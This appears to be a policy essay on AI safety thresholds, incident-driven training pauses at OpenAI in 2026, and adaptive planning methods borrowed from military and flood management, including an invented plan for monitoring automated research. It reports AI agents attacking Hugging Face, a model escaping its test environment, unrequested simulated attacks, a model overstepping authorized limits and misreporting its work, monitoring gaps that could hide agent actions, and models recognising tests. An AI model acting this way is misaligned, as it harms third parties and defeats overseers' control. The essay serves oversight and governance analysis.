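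Test results for Astra's own behavior also depended on who ran the tests. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). Training may have taught Astra to avoid situations like the July attack without making it more cautious in general. If so, a trigger based only on OpenAI's test would have missed the problem.

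### Two pauses and a shelved release

The pauses in training had different causes from the ratings. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped some uses of its models. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28.

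OpenAI's accounts of the reason for the pause differ slightly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, cited both the attack and the early evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI said the pause followed the attack and was meant to harden its training systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also linked the slowdown to a model's escape from its test environment. The attack was probably the main cause, but the two events were less than three weeks apart, so nobody can fully separate their effects.

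The framework's entry on High cyber capability had already warned that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The framework therefore required protections against misaligned models, but only for large-scale internal deployment. The attack began in an evaluation, which this requirement did not cover, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not been monitoring all training and other model runs that used tools.

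The August post introduced a better trigger for this kind of event. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The trigger specifies an observable, an action and a deadline, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

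On September 20 a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was of the highest priority, staff missed their own deadline by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system will help if the delay was technical, but much less if people spent the time deciding what to do.

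OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a much broader step than the 30-minute rule required. It used teams of AI agents to try to break out of the rebuilt systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days. The restart became public on October 23, in an announcement covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

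In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within what users had authorized and at reporting accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar." Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the trade-off behind the decision, in which training a model to persist past obstacles can also teach it to overstep limits. OpenAI will keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

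### Thresholds or surprises

| Case | What people observed | Trigger beforehand | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Possible help with weapons | Yes, Anthropic's third level | Anthropic | Release with stronger protections |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Possible help for novices with biological weapons | Yes, High | OpenAI | Release with safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Possible automation of cyberattacks | Yes, High | OpenAI | Release with safeguards |
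| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Test results near, then above, the Critical level | Yes, Critical | OpenAI | Some work paused, then release with limited cyber features |
| Training pause announced in August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's early results | For Astra's results, not for an attack | OpenAI, after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Two weeks without some training, and longer for the largest run |
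| Training pause of September 2026 | A model in training reached the internet | For stopping the affected run, not for a general pause | OpenAI | 11 days without training of the most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Overstepping of limits and inaccurate reports | An internal standard, but no published threshold | OpenAI's safety staff | No release |

Published thresholds prompted action in the first four cases, and each of those models reached users. The widest halts in training followed incidents, and OpenAI based the only cancellation of a release on a standard it had not published. The partial pause on Astra is the closest example of a threshold halting development, but OpenAI ordered it 18 days after learning what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The company might have been less strict if there had been fewer incidents that summer.

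The thresholds were still useful. They had already led OpenAI to build cyber safeguards and test for dangerous skills, and the public learned of Astra's abilities from the August 7 announcement, nearly four weeks before its release. An incident could not have provided that advance notice. But a planner who assumed that a published threshold would stop training would have had no clear precedent for it.

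The table also leaves out cases that outsiders can't see. A company may test a model, decide it falls just short of a threshold and carry on without telling anyone how close it was. Seven cases, six of them from one company, are weak evidence for a general rule. OpenAI has also disclosed more about its incidents than many companies would, so the list partly reflects its candor.

After the incidents, OpenAI moved from fixed capability levels toward reviews at every stage. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would become a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, that a system is acceptably safe. By November 18, according to OpenAI's *Managing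 frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

A safety case requires the developer to show that a model is safe, while a capability threshold requires somebody to show that it is dangerous. The new approach of requiring safety cases could therefore catch a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problem lay outside the three tracked areas. However, a safety case is harder for outsiders to check than a threshold such as a test score above 80 percent, because readers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

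### Whether companies move their own thresholds

Critics say that companies keep a threshold only until a model approaches it. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its earlier commitment not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Three months later it released its first model rated High. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, and five months later METR thought the company's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold.

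OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents two companies from endlessly undercutting each other, but the least careful developer can still set the level of protection that everyone else has to exceed.

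The companies reply that nobody in 2023 knew enough to set good thresholds. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about its policy's shortcomings from more than two years of using it. OpenAI said it removed "low" and "medium" because those levels played no practical part in its work. The old limit also applied to a model's risk after protections, so it wouldn't necessarily have blocked a well-protected High model. Karnofsky had argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) for releasing risk policies early and improving them through revisions as companies use them.

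The reply is convincing about the thresholds but much less so about the consequences of crossing them. A rule that depends on whether a model "could" help a novice build a weapon is hard to apply, and people who have run the tests will write a better one. But the natural remedy for an ambiguous threshold is to clarify it, or to start with a less burdensome response and keep the more burdensome one for stronger evidence. Anthropic instead removed the firm pause and cited competition, which has no bearing on whether the threshold was well drawn.

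The timing of the changes also suggests that companies both learn from accidents and respond to competition. The most demanding new rules, on monitoring and on isolating models during training, came after the Hugging Face attack, and companies dropped their best-known promises to hold back before anyone had to keep them. If companies revised their rules only because they had learned more, some rules would probably have become stricter before a model reached them. OpenAI's 2025 revision is a partial exception, since it added protections against misaligned models. There are too few revisions to tell whether learning or competition has the stronger influence.

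California law requires a large developer that materially changes its published framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification can come after the change takes effect, so the law doesn't guarantee outsiders a chance to object beforehand.

Outside assessors may eventually provide a better check. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that will examine its models, training and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have six people there for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.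 The assessors will be able to say publicly whether the evidence supports OpenAI's ratings, but OpenAI's leadership will still decide what to do about the ratings.

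## Revising mitigation plans as evidence arrives

When a developer rewrites its safety thresholds after an accident, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or given in to competition, because nobody wrote down beforehand what should change the thresholds. A mitigation plan can include this information by listing the beliefs it depends on, the observations that would show one of them to be wrong, and the measures people would turn to next. Military planners and water engineers have each developed a method for writing such plans.

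### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into a single likely future, and the end of the Cold War made that look unwise. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead started from an organization's existing plan and looked for ways it could fail.

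Suppose a government's AI plan relies on testing models before their release. The five steps might go as follows.

1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. Here, officials assume that a model can do little harm before its release.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. Officials decide how far ahead to look, then list plausible changes in that period that would make each assumption false. A developer might use a powerful model internally for months, or a model might escape during a test.
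3. Choose indicators for each vulnerable assumption. Officials could track how long developers use models before releasing them, and how far internal models outscore public ones.
4. Plan shaping actions, which try to stop an assumption from failing (or to make it fail, if that would be an improvement). The government could require tests before internal use as well as before release.
5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for the failure. The government could train a team to respond to an attack by an unreleased model.

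The last step takes the most imagination, because planners have to treat a possible failure as if it had already happened. Dewar and colleagues recommend writing a fictional but plausible world around the failed assumption and planning again from there. Officials would no longer need a fictional world for this assumption, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unreleased models.

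Few organizations keep a list of their assumptions. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. But there is little evidence that the method produces better plans. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing could prove in the short term that it does, and suggested judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, since planners may enjoy an exercise that doesn't help them.

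### Mapping when each measure stops being enough

Assumption-based planning produces a list of actions but gives less help with sequencing them. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues addressed this with adaptive pathways, a method they developed for the Rhine delta. It starts from the observation that most measures work only up to some amount of change. A measure reaches what they call an adaptation tipping point when it stops meeting its objective.

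The invented river town could use the method like this:

1. State what the plan must achieve, such as no more than one flood in a hundred years.
2. Find the rise in flood levels at which the present embankment would no longer achieve it.
3. List other measures, such as a higher embankment or fields that can store floodwater, and find the same limit for each.
4. Draw a map like a subway map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where the town can change to another line.
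5. Compare the routes by cost and side effects, then choose what to do first and which later options to protect.
6. Choose indicators and triggers that leave time to change lines before the current one ends, and redraw the map as evidence arrives.

Suppose the present embankment is good enough until flood levels rise by 20 centimeters. If levels rise 5 millimeters a year, it will last 40 years, and if they rise 10 millimeters a year, it will last 20. The limit is 20 centimeters in both scenarios, so people who disagree about the rate can still use the same map.

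The map also shows which choices rule out others. If the town lets a developer build houses on the storage fields, it loses that option, and it may not notice until the embankment is no longer enough.

### London's flood plan

Thames Estuary 2100, first published in 2012, is the plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods until the end of the century. The Environment Agency, the public body that runs the plan, reported in its review *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) that the defenses protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

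The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates in east London, closes when a tide threatens to come over the walls upstream. The Environment Agency wants closures to average no more than 50 a year, because frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and get in the way of ships. The Barrier closed about 200 times in almost 40 years, or about five times a year, but rising seas will make closures more frequent. Higher walls upstream would let engineers leave the gates open on more high tides. An average of 50 closures a year is therefore a tipping point for the present walls, and the agency uses projections of high tides to estimate when closures will reach it.

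The agency checks ten indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten years. The indicators cover sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defenses, Barrier operations, people and property, erosion, habitat, social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk. Each informs a particular part of the plan. For example, the agency puts the sea-level figures into the flood model and uses the population figures to help decide whether an area needs a different level of protection.

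In the 2021 review, the agency reported that the sea at Southend had risen by an average of 1.4 millimeters a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimeters a year since 1990. Another 15 centimeters would take 107 years at the slower rate and 42 at the faster one. River flows seemed to be increasing too, but the agency could not rule out chance, so it kept collecting data. It proposed changing when the walls should reach each height, but not how high they should eventually be.

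The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the results.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise defenses downstream | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time needed to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

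Two of these changes had more to do with people than with water, so someone monitoring only the sea would have missed them. The downstream deadline stayed at 2040, but planning for it now had to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. The agency also moved the Barrier decision ten years earlier to allow enough time for planning and approval, but kept the same date for having the new defense in place.

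The agency had originally favored two options, upgrading the existing Barrier and building a new one at Long Reach. During the review, it found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much more similar, so it kept them all open and promised to reassess them by 2030. It also corrected its projection of lost tidal habitat from 1,200 hectares to 598.

So far, the changes to the plan have been sensible on paper. But nobody has yet had to choose a new barrier and pay for it, which would be the plan's hardest test.

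### Which AI policies depend on timing

London can set most of its dates decades ahead, but governments planning for AI don't know whether they have two years or thirty. Sarma and colleagues therefore divide policies by how much they depend on the timeline.

Some policies are worth having on any timeline, such as building technical expertise inside government, developing the ability to test AI systems, tracking trends in their capabilities, and setting up forums for international coordination. Others depend on timing. Aggressive safety requirements in the near term make sense only if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not. For these policies, Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their assumption about timing openly and arrange to check it.

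They also match each area of policy to the evidence that should prompt action.

| Policy area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrated capabilities, before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, talent and infrastructure | Nothing, because the work should be continuous | Programs take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is costly |
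| Jobs and training | Observed job losses, wage changes and productivity shifts | Disruption may unfold over years, which gives time to respond |

The last row has an exception. If AI automated much office work quickly, governments would not have time to build an unemployment system after job losses appeared. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to create the capacity in advance and use labor data to decide when to deploy it.

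It makes sense to start preparing for powerful AI by training evaluators, and to make strict rules easy to reverse. People who favor early preparation argue that its downsides are small compared with those of being caught unprepared. If powerful AI arrives in 2050 instead of 2030, a government that trained evaluators too soon will still have them. But some precautions have larger downsides than they appear to. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over start-ups or hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can measure how much research they prevented. The argument for early preparation can also justify almost any amount of spending, since there is always a small chance of a disaster. These objections apply much more to strict rules than to training evaluators.

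Sarma and colleagues proposed two triggers for reassessment: AI completing multiweek software projects, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By late 2026, it was hard to tell whether either had been met. METR could not reliably measure performance on tasks anywhere near several weeks long. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of research in August, about halfway to the research threshold, but the share it led or collaborated on was well past that threshold. Whether the second trigger had been met therefore depended on whether collaboration counts as "substantial" automation.

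The date is uncertain even on the stricter reading. Claude's share had been under 1 percent in February. A straight line through the two figures reaches 50 percent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, on which growth is fastest in the middle, reaches it in October 2026. Planners who met once a year could easily learn months late that the share had passed 50 percent.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, and that none of these events dramatically changed policy on its own. But governments had rarely committed in advance to a response to those milestones, so their inaction is poor evidence about what a commitment would achieve. The warning is more persuasive for expensive measures, whose value depends on circumstances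 that nobody can fully foresee, than for a meeting to review the plan.

### A proposal to pace automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not explain what pacing would involve. In August, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggested a definition:

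1. Analysts identify which automated research activities could create severe risks, and set thresholds for them.
2. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it reasons to move computing power and staff out of those activities.
3. The company uses them to spread existing AI more widely, or to make AI and society safer.

Progress under this scheme could still be much faster than it is today. The institute worries that jumps in hacking ability like the one that came with Claude Mythos could happen every week or every day, before defenders could respond to the previous one.

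The proposal sets no numerical thresholds. It leaves them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation body, which would consult AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. CAISI's guidelines would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs, how to divide resources between capability and safety, and how to move researchers and computing power without ruining the companies. Crossing a threshold would lead to "consideration" of such a move, so it would be a reassessment trigger. The institute does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines yet. It thinks they are mainly useful for getting government and industry to plan together for what follows a sudden leap.

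Most of the proposal's 23 recommendations concern preparation. CAISI would get 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and place some of them inside AI companies. Government and industry would develop technology that lets countries check whether others are keeping an agreement. Other measures would strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the proposal, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that would cost little, or be clearly useful, even if automated research turned out to be safe.

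The proposal is weakest on data. A threshold for automated research needs figures on how much research AI does and how fast progress is going, but the institute recommends letting companies choose whether to publish these figures. It would require them to disclose only matters such as incidents and how they manage risk. A company approaching a threshold could therefore stop publishing the figures. CAISI's staff inside the company might still see the figures if the company let them in.

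Moving resources may also achieve less than it appears to. A developer that shifts computing power from research to customers earns more money, which it can later spend on research. The shift would delay research, but perhaps not by much.

### An invented plan with three branches

In this invented example, a developer's AI agents design 500 experiments a day, and its staff can review 2,000. The number of experiments doubles every four months. The national regulator fears that an AI system could hide flaws in its successor, so the plan requires a person or an automated system to check every experiment.

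The most vulnerable assumption is that people can do the checking. At the current rate, the agents will outrun the reviewers in eight months. An automated monitor takes six months to build and test, so the developer has two months to spare at most. Some measures therefore start now, whichever branch the plan later follows:

- The developer begins building the monitor.
- Outside evaluators inside the company receive the daily count of experiments and the computing power they use.
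- The developer agrees to keep enough reviewers for 2,000 experiments a day, even after the monitor is working.
- The regulator drafts an order to cap the number of experiments, and rehearses it with the developer twice a year.

Each month, the evaluators secretly plant 40 sabotaged experiments. The monitor passes if it catches at least 38. It is approved after passing two months in a row and loses approval if it fails.

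| Branch | Observation | What changes | What would relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | No more than 1,800 experiments a day | Nothing beyond the measures above | If the count stays below 1,000 for a year, the regulator reviews the plan quarterly instead of monthly |
| The monitor checks everything | Over 1,800 a day, with an approved monitor | People check the 2,000 most suspicious experiments each day | After 12 passes in a row, the tests become quarterly |
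| Experiments are capped | Over 1,800 a day without an approved monitor, or evaluators lose access to the data | Within a week, the developer limits experiments to 1,800 a day, or to the last verified count if lower, and moves spare computing power to safety research | The monitor passes two tests in a row and the evaluators have full access |

Requiring a monitor to pass twice makes it less likely to pass by luck. A monitor that really catches only 90 percent of sabotage would pass a single test 22 percent of the time, but two in a row only 5 percent of the time. However, a monitor that catches 97 percent would fail at least one of two tests 22 percent of the time, which would keep the cap in place longer than necessary.

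Some observations change only the dates in a plan, as faster sea-level rise does in London. If the number of experiments began to double every two months, in four months the agents would be running more experiments than the reviewers could check. The monitor would be about two months late, and the cap would apply until it was ready. The regulator would not need a new plan, but it would want to warn the developer as soon as the evaluators noticed the change.

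The promise to keep the reviewers preserves a fallback, as keeping houses off the storage fields does, though it may look wasteful once the monitor works. If the developer dismissed the reviewers and the monitor later failed, nobody could check even 1,800 experiments, and the regulator would have to choose between unchecked research and a near-complete halt.

The plan has weaknesses that more data would not remove. The evaluators can plant only the kinds of sabotage they have thought of, and an AI system might hide its work better than they do. The 95 percent pass mark is also a judgment, because nobody knows how much undetected sabotage would be dangerous.

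### Who monitors and who sees the data

Even a good plan can fail if the people who have the data have no contact with the people who must act. The water-management paper *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* therefore addresses who should monitor what, when and for whom.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the central work of monitoring AI themselves. Officials could hire universities or companies for parts of it, but the government would set the aims and keep the core data. This would connect the people taking measurements with the people making policy, and train public servants to understand the technology. Whittlestone and Clark also distinguished measuring something once from monitoring it over time. One test can show how well AI attacks software, but it takes a series of tests on both attack and defense to show that attackers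 are gaining an advantage. Without public monitoring, they predicted, companies would pay for monitoring that served their own commercial interests.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, have started to evaluate how well AI can do AI research on its own. The UK institute has also tried testing models before release, which Sarma and colleagues say requires secure handling of information and trusted relationships with developers. The institute is not a regulator, so if it finds a worrying result, it has to persuade someone else to act.

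The European Commission has more power, since it can fine companies under the AI Act, but it needed outside expertise. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* reports that in late 2025 the Commission gave contracts to METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp, a US company that stress-tests AI for vulnerabilities. Their work is meant to help officials judge whether AI models might escape human oversight, so any warning would go to a regulator that can act on it. But the Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic all rely partly on METR, so a mistake in METR's methods could mislead both the regulator and the companies it regulates.

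Companies have the best data and choose what to publish. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly early in the year. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. These figures show rapid adoption but don't measure how much useful research the agents did. OpenAI said it would keep reporting its progress while protecting security and proprietary information.

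US law fills few of these gaps. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's law nor New York's requires disclosures specific to automated research, and in its view neither would have forced OpenAI to reveal the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require confidential reports on the risks of using models internally. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover internal models that have shown they can materially speed up AI research without being prompted to do so. Either bill would give officials earlier notice than a law that applies only after release.

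### Why warnings go unheeded

The right person can receive a warning and still not act on it. Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's air bases. Analysts saw Egyptian troops gathering at the Suez Canal and mostly thought they were there for an exercise. Egypt attacked without the aircraft, relying on antiaircraft missiles to protect its troops.

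The analysts had a clear assumption and a sensible indicator for it, but they watched for only one way the assumption could fail. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to look for several, since there is usually more than one. Someone monitoring AI would make the same mistake by waiting for the full automation of research before expecting a speed-up.

People can accept the findings of an exercise and still fail to act on them, since an exercise doesn't come with a budget or a deadline. In 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared for one. Many of the recommendations were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

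These cases don't show that governments should act on every warning, because they are a biased sample. People remember ignored warnings that came true and forget the ones that officials were right to ignore. The cases still suggest checking whether somebody has the authority, money and time to respond to warnings before spending more on better indicators.

Sarma and colleagues give another reason why officials ignore forecasts. A minister who is told that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether anything she does would change that chance. She could act on a pair of conditional forecasts, such as 20 percent if she does nothing and 8 percent if she orders a particular safeguard. It would also help if her staff had already drafted the order and she had to publish her reasons for refusing to sign it.

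Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months, with each review covering near misses and changes in how much AI does on its own. Stricter controls would take effect automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appeared. Xavier acknowledges that the framework is untested, but a fixed schedule at least prevents officials from postponing reviews until they have time.

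### Where the comparison with floods fails

The Environment Agency intended to publish its revised Thames plan in 2022 and published it in April 2023, a delay that made no difference to London's safety. If AI time horizons continued to double every four months, they would grow more than 30,000-fold in the five years between two Thames reviews. That trend is unlikely to last so long, but a plan for AI research probably needs monthly data and the authority to act between reviews.

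London's engineers also know roughly how much water their walls can hold back. Nobody knows what share of research can be automated before the automation becomes dangerous, or whether that share is the right thing to measure. AI planners will therefore have to revise their thresholds as well as their dates. This gives companies more opportunities to argue for a convenient change, so a plan should state who can move a threshold and what evidence they need.

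The most important difference from monitoring a river is that AI developers can react to the indicators. A developer that knows about the limit of 1,800 experiments could combine ten small experiments into one, or move some research to another country. Dewar and colleagues warned army planners that an indicator might be deliberately misleading, and people monitoring AI need the same caution. AI models may add to the problem, since some can already recognize when they are being tested. The evaluators in the invented plan also track computing power because it is harder to disguise than the number of experiments.

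The developer's reactions can also help. A developer that sees a cap approaching can hire reviewers, finish its monitor early or slow its agents down, whereas Londoners cannot slow the rise of the sea. Shaping actions therefore matter far more for AI than for floods. They work best when the developer benefits more from honesty than from concealment. For this reason, the invented plan imposes the cap when evaluators lose access to the data, so a developer with a high count would gain nothing by shutting them out.
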